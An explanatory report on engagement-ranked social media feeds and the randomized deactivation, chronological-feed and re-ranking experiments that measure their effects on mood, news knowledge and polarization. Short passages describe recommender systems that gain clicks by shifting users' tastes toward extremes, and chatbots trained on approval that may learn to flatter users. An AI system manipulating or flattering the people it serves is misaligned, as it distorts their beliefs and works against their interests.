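# What social media deactivation and feed experiments show about the harms of engagement ranking

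## How engagement ranking works and how its effects are measured

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and X (Twitter until 2023) show each user a feed, a scrolling list of posts. The simplest kind, a chronological feed, shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Most large platforms use engagement ranking instead. A machine-learning system estimates how likely the user is to click, watch, like, comment on or share each post, and puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top.

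Critics say that engagement ranking makes people unhappier and distorts their beliefs, especially about politics. Researchers have tested these claims in large randomized experiments. In some, they paid people to deactivate their accounts for weeks. In others, they switched users back to a chronological feed or changed the order of posts while people kept scrolling. Many of the measured effects are smaller than the critics' claims suggest. How much harm a small effect rules out depends on what the researchers changed and how precisely they measured the result.

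### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Twitter's ranking system is a useful example because the company released much of its code in March 2023. Twitter said it began each feed by gathering about 1,500 candidate posts from a pool of hundreds of millions, with an average of half from accounts the user followed and half from accounts they did not. A neural network then scored every candidate. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) lists the network's inputs, which included the post's topic, whether it had an image, the user's history, the author's past success and how often the user had engaged with that author. For each candidate, the network estimated ten probabilities, including the chance that the user would like the post, reply to it, or retweet it (share it with their own followers).

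To rank posts, the system combines each post's ten predicted probabilities into one score. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the rule as S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … , where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is a fixed weight for that action. The system sorts the posts by S, applies some filters to keep the feed varied, and mixes in advertisements. The weights Twitter published in 2023 included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like with the same predicted probability.

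Here are three invented posts, scored for one invented user on those three actions alone:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jibe: "Dog owners are selfish" | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0.015 + 0.010 + 0.540 = 0.565 |
| A friend's wedding photo | 20% | 1% | 1% | 0.100 + 0.010 + 0.135 = 0.245 |
| A clear guide to a new tax rule | 8% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.040 + 0.040 + 0.068 = 0.148 |

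The jibe ranks first, with more than double the wedding photo's score, even though the user is almost seven times as likely to like the photo. Nearly all of the jibe's score comes from a 4% chance of a reply, and the formula gives angry and grateful replies the same weight. If all three actions were weighted equally, the jibe would rank last.

Facebook also gave comments and reshares more weight than likes. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked company documents, lists one point for a like and, as of January 2018, five for a reshare and 15 to 30 for a text comment. Later that year Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained about the results in an email that The Wall Street Journal (2021) found quoted in internal Facebook documents. A BuzzFeed list of things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from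 people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Its news videos and its articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach people. This is one anecdote from a company with money at stake, but it is a real example of the pattern illustrated by the dog-owner post.

A ranking model predicts what a user will do, but how much each action should count is the company's judgment, as Li and Gao point out. Companies revise these weights often. In the first version of Twitter's 2023 weights, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, and the company later cut this to 13.5. X left the weights out of its next code release, in January 2026, "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. They reappeared that August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки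 ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), lists weights of 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost, 0.5 for a like, 20 for copying a post's link to share it, −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting a post. After some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, X explained that each weight multiplies the predicted chance that the particular viewer will take that action, and that the average chance of a report is over a thousand times lower than that of a like.

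Under the August 2026 weights the jibe still scores higher, with 0.225 against 0.160 for the photo. But if there is also a 0.2% chance that the user taps "not interested" on the jibe, and no chance that they do so on the photo, the jibe loses 0.086 and drops to second place. Small changes in the settings can reorder a feed. In a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, called the reply predictor the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a response). Bier added that boosting it fifteenfold for friends' posts, in July 2026, had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Both claims rest on his word, without published figures. X has continued to tune the weights since then. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the public code in December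 2026, Mick lists "not interested" at −55.72 and a like at 0.708. Any trial therefore measures the ranker running at the time, and a result from 2020 or 2023 may not apply to the current one.

The worked example has two limits. First, a post with twice the score does not get twice the audience. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argued in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the way score turns into reach depends on a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, which nobody can work out from the code. Second, a heavy weight on replies need not favour the worse post. Arguments may draw many replies, but dubious news seems to get more of its engagement from likes and retweets. Li and Gao compared tweets from the 2024 US election that had drawn equal total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on tweets linking to low-credibility sources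 and 46.4% on tweets linking to high-credibility ones.

### The claim in separate links

The charge against engagement ranking bundles several claims, and an experiment can test one of them while leaving the others open:

- Optimization changes the content. A ranked feed holds more provocative or otherwise harmful posts than the same person would see without the ranker.
- The content changes people. Reading those posts worsens their mood or shifts their beliefs.
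- Time on the platform displaces better things. Ranking keeps people scrolling for longer, at the expense of sleep, friends or whatever else they would have done.

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to switch off their account for a set period. This is the most direct test of displacement, because researchers can ask people what they did with the freed hours and whether they felt better. Some of those hours may go to other apps, which is called substitution. But deactivation removes the whole platform, including ranked posts, friends' news, group events, advertisements and the habit of checking. If people feel better afterwards, the platform was harming them in some way, though the experiment can't show whether ranking was responsible, since they might have felt just as much better after leaving a version of Facebook that didn't rank posts.

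Switching people to a chronological feed removes engagement ranking but keeps the platform. Researchers can record what each group saw to test whether ranking changes the content, then survey both groups to find out whether the difference affected them. Of the designs, this one most directly tests whether engagement ranking causes harm, but it still changes several things at once. Posts from strangers mostly disappear, accounts that post all day take up more of the feed, and people may get bored and close the app sooner, so a change in mood could come from the content or from the shorter visits.

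In narrower re-ranking trials, researchers change the order or selection of posts while people keep using the platform, usually targeting one kind of content, such as insults. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension that caught the top 30 to 50 posts Facebook, Reddit or X was about to show and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, delete or add posts. Such a trial tests whether a given kind of content changes the people who read it, but not whether engagement ranking put that content in their feeds. A null result for insults is also no evidence about other content, such as celebrity photos. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so it didn't change what participants read on their phones.

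All of these designs normally compare individuals, and so they miss spillovers, meaning effects of one person's treatment on other people.

### Reading the results

People who use social media heavily differ from people who don't. For example, lonely people may scroll more, which would make heavy users unhappier even if scrolling had no effect. Randomized experiments address this by assigning feeds by chance. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, in loneliness and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from the treatment or from luck. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of five alternative rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' usual order.

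Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people to quit Instagram and 700 do. Comparing only those 700 with the control group would lose the benefit of randomization, because the people who quit may already have been happier or less attached to Instagram. The intention-to-treat effect compares all 1,000 people asked to quit, including the 300 who didn't, with the control group. If quitting adds one point of happiness for those who quit and nothing for the rest, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.7 points. Dividing this by the 70% who complied gives the one-point effect on those who quit, provided the request itself did not affect those who ignored it.

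Researchers measure happiness, news knowledge and political attitudes in different units, so they convert effects into standard deviations (SD), which describe how much scores vary between people. If happiness scores on a ten-point scale have an SD of 2 points, an improvement of 0.2 points is 0.1 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, that improvement would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

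Much of the political research measures affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55 degrees. Stray and colleagues note that the average gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The alternative rankers in their trial narrowed the gap by about 1.5 degrees, equivalent to about two and a half years of that growth.

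Surveys that measure many outcomes can show effects by chance. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a treatment that does nothing will still appear to affect about one outcome in twenty. A team that tests twenty unrelated outcomes of such a treatment has a 64% chance of at least one false positive, and could then write its paper around that result. Preregistration prevents this by having researchers publicly fix their outcomes and analysis before they see the data. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten primary outcomes and reported that three had changed, so readers can weigh those against the seven that had not.

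Every estimate has some random error, and the confidence interval shows how much. A trial might find an improvement of 0.10 SD with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.16, which means the data are reasonably compatible with any true effect in that range. Over many repeated trials, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true effect. When the interval excludes zero, researchers call the effect statistically significant, however small it is. The polarization index in the trial by Stray and colleagues fell by a statistically significant 0.027 SD, a shift from the 50th percentile to roughly the 49th.

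In arguments about social media, the opposite mistake of reading "not statistically significant" as "no effect" is more common. Two trials of the same feed change, for example, could both give results that are not significant.

| | People per group | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trial | 200 | 0.10 SD | −0.10 to 0.30 SD |
| Large trial | 20,000 | 0.01 SD | −0.01 to 0.03 SD |

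The small trial's result is compatible with slight harm, no effect, and a benefit of 0.30 SD, which would be large for a change that takes so little effort. The trial was too small to distinguish between them. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, a trial of that size would reach significance only about one time in six. The large trial's whole interval lies within 0.05 SD of zero. If that is the smallest effect worth caring about, one can fairly say that the average effect is near zero. Making an interval ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many people.

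Stray and colleagues write that several earlier feed changes on Facebook and Instagram had "robust null effects" on political attitudes. The strength of this evidence against critics of engagement ranking depends on the width of the confidence intervals and on which part of their claim each feed change could test.

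## Why engagement ranking is expected to do harm, and what it puts in the feed

Clicks and likes only roughly measure what people want, which by itself should make a feed mediocre rather than harmful. Computer scientists and economists have offered several reasons to expect harm, and these reasons lead to different predictions.

### Making users easier to predict

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users, as well as by finding posts that suit them. It is easier to choose posts that predictable people will click on, and Russell suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable. If so, a system that maximizes clicks over a long period would tend to push people toward the extremes, without anyone at the company intending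 it.

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives a similar example without the politics. A music service rewards its recommender for total listening, and fans of Band C listen far more than fans of Band A. If recommendations can shift people's tastes, the recommender scores higher by turning fans of Band A into fans of Band C.

A ranking system benefits from making users more partisan only if it counts future clicks. Suppose that a person with mixed views clicks on 10% of posts and a committed partisan on 12%, and that the system loses 15 clicks while converting one into the other. Over the 1,000 posts after the conversion, the partisan clicks 20 more times, so a system that counts those clicks has a net gain of 5. A system that scores each post by its chance of an immediate click doesn't count them. Twitter's published ranker worked this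 second way, so its formula didn't reward changing users. A company that keeps whichever ranker holds users longest could still come to favor rankers that change users as Russell describes, though more slowly.

Russell predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. His argument depends on feeds being able to change people's tastes, and he doesn't estimate by how much. If they can do so only slightly, the mechanism is real but the harm is negligible. The predicted change is also gradual, so a trial lasting a few weeks could miss it, and switching someone to a chronological feed may not undo years of earlier influence.

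### Impulsive choices and considered ones

A feed could also fail people without changing them. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that tries to make users happy but can see only how long they stay. They compare it to a well-meaning party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

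The user in the model looks at one post after another. Each post has a probability p of hooking the user's impulsive side, in which case they go straight on to the next post without thinking. Otherwise their considered side decides whether to leave. The considered side gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post there is a probability q that it still wants more. For every post, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise have done with the time.

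A visit therefore has two phases. The user wants to be there for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive side keeps them scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

Posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the considered side doesn't open the app in the first place. Here are some invented feeds with v = 2 and W = 1:

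| Feed | p | q | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
| Posts that often hook the user | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 6 |
| Posts that hook the user even more often | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Posts that nearly always hook the user | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 20 |

A company that tracks only the length of visits would see almost the same success at 19 posts as at 20, even though one of those feeds doubles the user's benefit and the other removes nine-tenths of it. Visits also keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.91, when the user quits, so the company would get no warning.

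Kleinberg and colleagues allow that a post that hooks people may also be worth more to them, so catchier posts aren't necessarily bad. If the value of each post in the original feed rises to 2 + p, the net benefit climbs from 10 to about 14.7 as p goes from 0 to 0.68, then falls to zero near p = 0.95. Over that range, visits lengthen steadily from 10 posts to nearly 30. Predicting whether catchier posts help or harm users therefore requires knowing where a real platform sits on that curve, but p, q and v are all hard to observe.

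The model also contradicts critics who expect people to feel better after quitting. Its users open the app only when they expect to gain from it, and they judge this correctly, so paying them to leave would make them worse off on average. An engagement-ranked feed can provide only a small part of the benefit a platform could have offered and still be better than nothing. If quitting makes people happier, the cause must be something the model leaves out, such as users misjudging how long they will stay or opening the app out of habit.

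### Rewarding the most active users

Both of those arguments concern one user and one ranker. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when one person's clicks determine what the next person sees. The ranker moves a news story up the list when people click on it, and gives it a bonus when they also like or share it. Extreme stories rise in the ranking if people click more on stories near the top and prefer stories from their own side, and if people with extreme views like and share more often.

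To measure how people click on and share news, one study asked 432 people in the United States to choose from ten reports of the same event by outlets across the political spectrum. Each step up the list raised a story's chance of a click by about 9%, which makes a story roughly twice as likely to be clicked at the top as in tenth place. After clicking, about half of the people with strongly left or strongly right views said they would like or share the story, compared with 30% to 40% of everyone else.

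In the version that rewarded engagement, a click followed by a like or share counted 101 times as much as a click alone. A hundred clicks from strong partisans, 50 of them followed by a like, would earn a story 5,100 points. A hundred clicks from moderates, 35 of them followed by a like, would earn 3,600. Stories that strong partisans favour therefore rise, and less partisan readers on the same side then see them near the top and click on them too.

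D'Ignazi and colleagues then ran the loop with 1,534 people, whose choices updated the lists for later participants. Some saw a shared list ranked only by clicks. Others saw separate lists for left, centre and right, with the large bonus for likes and shares. On the separate lists, left- and right-leaning people clicked about 20% more often on extreme stories from their own side, and mostly clicked less on centrist stories as a result. People in the centre showed no significant change.

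The researchers did estimate the size of the effect this theory predicts, but only for clicks on a survey site, and they did not measure attitudes. They also changed two things at once, and in their simulations, separating the lists by political group raised polarization more than the bonus did. The comparison list ranked stories by clicks, so we can't tell from the trial how either version differs from a chronological feed.

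### Two timelines for the same person

If these arguments are right about real platforms, an engagement-ranked feed should contain more hostile, partisan posts than a chronological one, and more posts that people say they don't want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) tested both predictions in a preregistered study on Twitter.

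In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranker had chosen for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Each participant then rated both sets, about twenty tweets in total, shuffled together. Since each person judged both timelines, differences between people can't explain the results.

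| Outcome | Engagement-ranked minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Anger the reader felt, all tweets | +0.27 SD |
| Anger the reader felt, political tweets | +0.37 SD |
| Author's hostility to the side the reader opposes | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feeling toward the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
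| Reader's feeling toward their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

All these differences remained statistically significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The pattern was the same when GPT-4, rather than participants, rated the tweets' authors. On Twitter in early 2023, then, engagement ranking did show users angrier and more partisan content, and the effect on anger was not small.

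The results on preferences are more mixed. Users disliked the political tweets that the ranker picked for them, as expected from the story of the chips. But across all tweets they slightly preferred the ranker's choices, which left them a little happier (0.12 SD) but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. This is evidence against the idea that engagement ranking fills the whole feed with junk.

Milli and colleagues divided these differences by the standard deviation of ratings in the chronological timeline, so the 0.47 SD describes tweets and isn't comparable to the 0.027 SD by which Stray and colleagues shifted people's feelings about the parties. The ratings of the opposing side do describe people, but they measure reactions to a tweet the person had just read, and nobody checked whether those reactions lasted until the next day.

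Only the ranked timeline drew on accounts the user didn't follow, which may explain some of the extra anger. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general (53% were under 35, compared with 33% in a 2020 national survey) and more often Democrats (56%, compared with 43%).

The researchers also tried a ranking based on what people said they wanted. From each person's twenty or so tweets, they picked the ten the person had rated highest, breaking ties at random. This exploratory timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own, and it contained less political hostility. Nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and tweets by political opponents became rarer. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the rankings.

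So a feed that gives people what they ask for can be more pleasant without being fairer to their opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility toward opponents, the timeline contained much less of it and no longer tilted further toward the reader's own side. The exercise can't show how either version would work on a real platform, which has many more tweets to choose from, because it used only twenty, half of them already selected for engagement.

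### What platforms' own tests found

Companies compare feeds on far more people than academics can recruit, but they publish few of the results. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms, and presents their claims alongside leaked and published evidence.

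Several platforms keep a random group of users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years. Those users spend substantially less time on the platform, and fewer of them keep coming back. In Twitter's group, which dates from 2016, people saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In a 2018 test at Facebook, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days but was still dropping when the test ended. Engagement ranking clearly increases use of the platform, as companies intend, and a short trial may understate the effect.

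Many participants also said the posts with the highest predicted engagement tend to score worse on measures of quality such as informativeness, clickbait and toxicity. In an internal Facebook analysis from 2020, users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it was among the 1% or 2% with the widest reach. Several participants had found the pattern stronger for politics and health. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop said they also rank political and health posts differently.

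By Twitter's own figures, however, people on its chronological feed saw "marginally abusive" posts at a rate about 8% higher than people on the ranked feed. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the ranked feed also contained quality terms, which push down posts that a classifier flags. This need not contradict the February 2023 results, since a ranker can promote partisan anger while a filter catches some of the abuse. But it complicates every chronological trial, because the ranked feed combines engagement predictions with the company's efforts to limit their side effects, and switching to a chronological feed may remove both.

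Facebook tested the filters separately. It removed several quality terms for a random group of users, the most important being those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were seeing only about 0.4% more posts than others, and after two years they were less active. YouTube found something similar when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's. Both results are roughly what the model of impulsive users would predict, with junk holding people for a while and then driving them away.

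These tests also suggest that a platform can improve its feed without losing users. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a signal based on user surveys to one platform's ranker. Engagement, retention and content quality all improved in a 14-day test. The alternative rankers that Stray and colleagues tried reduced time spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it by about 0.3 minutes a day on X.

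The effects on people were much harder to find. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking often alter how many users report a specific experience, such as seeing nudity, but typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, for example, reports of feeling worse by comparison with others fell by 2% and general well-being did not change.

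An average effect below 0.05 SD could still hide a larger effect on a few people, such as those with eating disorders whose feeds fill up with diet videos. The figure also gives less independent support to the published trials than it may seem to, because it is based partly on public studies, mostly those that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran with academics around the 2020 US election. The rest of its basis is the experience of platform staff, which outsiders can't check.

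### Facebook's 2018 change

The best-known case against engagement ranking concerns the change to Facebook's weights that Jonah Peretti complained about. Mosseri, the head of Facebook's News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), saying that Facebook would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site and to get more out of it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that the company was also worried because likes, comments and reshares had all declined during 2017.

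Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that Facebook chose the new weights in little more than a month. Staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and combined the answers with data from earlier experiments. Facebook also scaled the points for each action by how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. After that discount, a 30-point comment from a stranger still earned nine points.

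Staff soon saw problems. In a November 2018 memo, they reported that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments under them were more negative. Political parties in several European countries told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, Hagey and Horwitz report.

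These accounts are specific and come from several countries, but parties might also give them to excuse their own attacks. The outside evidence is weaker. Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* describes an analysis by the tracking company NewsWhip that found divisive topics and angry reactions prominent on Facebook a year later, but the analysis had no comparison group. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages over 15 months. That count starts with the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017, which could easily have caused a rise in insults by themselves.

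Facebook also ran a randomized comparison, in which it left some users on the old ranking for six months and then surveyed 100,000 people. Cunningham and colleagues report that the two groups did not differ in general well-being, and that the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating was 0.5% higher under the new ranking. If the groups were equal in size, the survey would measure the difference between them to within about 0.012 SD, so any average harm to the people who got the new feed would have to be small.

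But the survey could not have detected the harm that the parties described. If a Polish party starts to post more attacks, people on the old ranking also see more of them, so the difference between the groups stays near zero however nasty the debate becomes. The old ranking also counted likes, comments and shares, so the survey compared two forms of engagement ranking and included no feed without it.

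Later changes show that the weights affected what people saw. Facebook's formula had given a bonus to posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed down a long chain of reshares. In early tests, cutting this bonus for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that cut in the spring of 2020. According to Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg resisted extending it to other posts if it would reduce engagement. An angry reaction was worth five points in 2018 but only 1.5 by 2020, and that September Facebook planned to cut it to zero.

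Critics make a similar charge against chatbots, which companies train partly on users' approval and which may therefore learn to flatter people. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which they randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Feed experiments test something different, because they change which of other people's posts someone sees, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies.

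## Paying people to deactivate Facebook and Instagram

The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow helped lead the two largest experiments on leaving social media, which took place in the United States before the 2018 midterm elections and the 2020 presidential election. People who stayed off Facebook felt slightly better on average and knew less about recent news. The effects on their political attitudes were less consistent.

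### Four weeks without Facebook in 2018

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019; published in the American Economic Review in 2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited people through a Facebook advertisement for a study of "internet browsing". It didn't mention quitting Facebook, so it was unlikely to attract mainly people who already wanted to quit. About 1.9 million users saw the advertisement, and 2,743 of them went on to receive a price offer.

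The researchers asked each person to name the smallest payment for which they would deactivate their account for four weeks, and a computer then made an offer. People whose minimum was below the offer received the full offer if they stayed off. Everyone else kept using their accounts as usual. People did best by answering honestly, because their stated minimum determined only whether they took the deal, while the computer set the price. The computer randomly offered nearly everyone either $102 or nothing.

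The main results come from 1,661 people who were willing to deactivate Facebook for less than $102. The computer offered $102 to 580 of them and nothing to the other 1,081, who became the control group. The comparison leaves out the roughly 39% who wanted more money, who may be the people who benefit most from Facebook. The participants were also younger than Facebook users overall (52% were under 30, compared with 26%) and used the site for about 75 minutes a day.

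The deactivation ran from 12 October to 8 November, two days after the midterms, though participants could still use Facebook Messenger. The researchers checked participants' public profile pages and found the paid group's accounts deactivated on 90% of checks, compared with 2% for the control group. Only 24 of the 1,661 participants failed to finish the final survey, so dropout can't explain much of any difference between the groups.

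Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day. People reported spending more time watching television alone (0.17 SD), doing other things alone away from screens (0.25 SD) and being with friends and family (0.16 SD). They also reported spending less time on other social media. The study's design may partly explain that drop, because using a Facebook account to log in to another app would have reactivated the account.

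An index of wellbeing improved by 0.09 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.17. Life satisfaction improved the most, by 0.12 SD. Happiness rose by 0.08 SD, or 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, while anxiety fell by 0.10 SD and depression by 0.09 SD. Loneliness fell by 0.03 SD, which was not statistically significant, and people didn't name significantly more friends whom they had met in person that week. These last two results give little support to the idea that Facebook makes people unhappy mainly by keeping them from their friends.

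These questions covered the previous four weeks. Allcott and colleagues also texted people daily to ask how they felt at that moment. Those answers improved by 0.01 to 0.06 SD, and none of the changes were statistically significant. Someone who looks back over a month may be judging the experience of quitting as well as remembering their mood, which is less likely when they report how they feel right now. But the margins of error on the two kinds of question overlap heavily, so the difference may be due to chance.

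The paid group also had $102 that the control group didn't. The money probably explains little of the improvement, since an extra $10,000 of income was associated with only 0.027 SD more wellbeing in the same sample. However, a small windfall might lift people's mood by more than that comparison suggests.

The average effect combines very different experiences. One participant had gone back to reading books and playing the piano. Another, a self-described introvert, felt "very cut off from people that I like". Deactivation helped people less if they were already happy or had a busy social life offline. The benefit was not significantly larger for heavy users than for light users, or for people who mostly scrolled than for people who posted and commented.

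The researchers also estimated the harm without using the experiment, by comparing the wellbeing of heavier and lighter users. They got 0.23 SD for the same amount of Facebook use, more than twice the experimental estimate. The difference may come from unhappy people using Facebook more.

### Less news and narrower disagreements

People who left Facebook spent about eight fewer minutes a day on news, a drop of 15%, and didn't make up for it elsewhere. The control group averaged 7.26 on ten quiz questions about recent events, and deactivation lowered that score by 0.14. A measure of news knowledge that combined quiz scores with how closely people said they followed politics fell by 0.19 SD. Their ability to recognize five fake stories did not change significantly.

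An index of seven measures of political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations. The largest change was in how often people saw news that helped them understand their own party's point of view rather than the other party's. This measure covers the news people saw, not their beliefs, and without it the fall in the index is no longer statistically significant.

The best evidence of a change in beliefs comes from nine policy questions, on subjects such as free trade and racial bias in policing. Issue polarization, or how closely people's answers follow their own party's average, fell by 0.10 SD. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 1.35 SD among people who had deactivated, about 8% smaller than the 1.47 SD gap in the control group.

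The effect on affective polarization is less clear. The gap in warmth toward the two parties narrowed by about 2 degrees on the feeling thermometer, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of nearly 5 degrees to a rise of almost 1. The result is consistent with no change and with the 1.5-degree fall that Stray and colleagues produced by reordering feeds.

### The price of staying away

After weighting the sample to resemble Facebook's American users, Allcott and colleagues found that the median person wanted $100 to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the mean was $180. Multiplying the mean by an estimated 172 million American users gives a value of $31 billion for every four weeks of the free service.

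People who left felt a little better, and about 80% of them said that leaving had been good for them. These answers are hard to reconcile with the prices above. If people know what is good for them, as they do in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, leaving should have made them worse off.

The researchers tested whether people overestimate how much they will miss Facebook and learn otherwise by leaving. They asked everyone how much they would need to be paid to stay off for a second four weeks, once before the first four weeks and again after them. Compared with the control group, people who had been away lowered their price by $14 to $18, or about 14%. This may overstate the change, because the first $102 offer seems to have raised the prices that the paid group named straight afterwards, and some of the later fall could be this effect wearing off.

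A month away therefore changed people's valuations only slightly, and they still wanted substantial sums to stay off longer. Part of the price may reflect practical problems, such as missing a group's announcements or losing access to apps that use a Facebook login. People may also care about things other than their mood, such as knowing what their friends are doing, in which case a high price and a small gain in happiness can both be accurate.

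In December, people who had deactivated reported using Facebook's phone app about 12 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a 23% reduction. But many were guessing, and among iPhone owners who copied the figure from their phone's settings, the difference was about 3 minutes, or 8%, and not statistically significant. Nine weeks after the experiment, 5% of the paid group still had their accounts deactivated, compared with 2.5% of the control group.

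### Six weeks off against one week off

The 2020 experiment was more than ten times as large and added Instagram. It was a partnership between academics and researchers at Meta, which paid the costs. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues published the political results in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) and the results on mood in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025).

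Meta placed invitations at the top of the feeds of 10.6 million adult Facebook users and 2.6 million adult Instagram users in the United States. The main analysis covers 19,857 people on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and agreed to leave it for $25 a week. Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part. The researchers weighted the sample to match each platform's users on characteristics such as race, party and education, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a wish to take a break.

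For each platform, the researchers offered a random 27% of participants $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the other 73% $25 to stay off it for only the first week. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five additional weeks away, from 30 September to 3 November, among people who had all just spent a week off the platform.

Deactivating may change how people answer surveys or how likely they are to drop out, so giving everyone a week off makes the groups more alike in these respects. But if a single week off lifts people's mood for a month, the control group gets that benefit too and the comparison won't show it. In 2018, by contrast, the control group had to leave for only 24 hours at the start.

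The timing of the last survey may also have weakened the results. Meta restored the accounts on 4 November, and participants had from then until 18 November to report how they had felt over the past four weeks. Someone who answered on the last day was describing a period that included two weeks back on the platform. The six-week group tended to answer earlier, but adjusting for response date made little difference to the mood results.

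Compliance was good but not perfect. During the five weeks, the control groups used the platform on about 90% of days and the six-week groups on 15% to 20%. The researchers scaled up their estimates to show the effect on people who stayed off the platform completely because of the payment. The intention-to-treat effects, which are not scaled up, are slightly smaller. For Facebook, the improvement in mood is about 0.05 SD instead of 0.060 SD.

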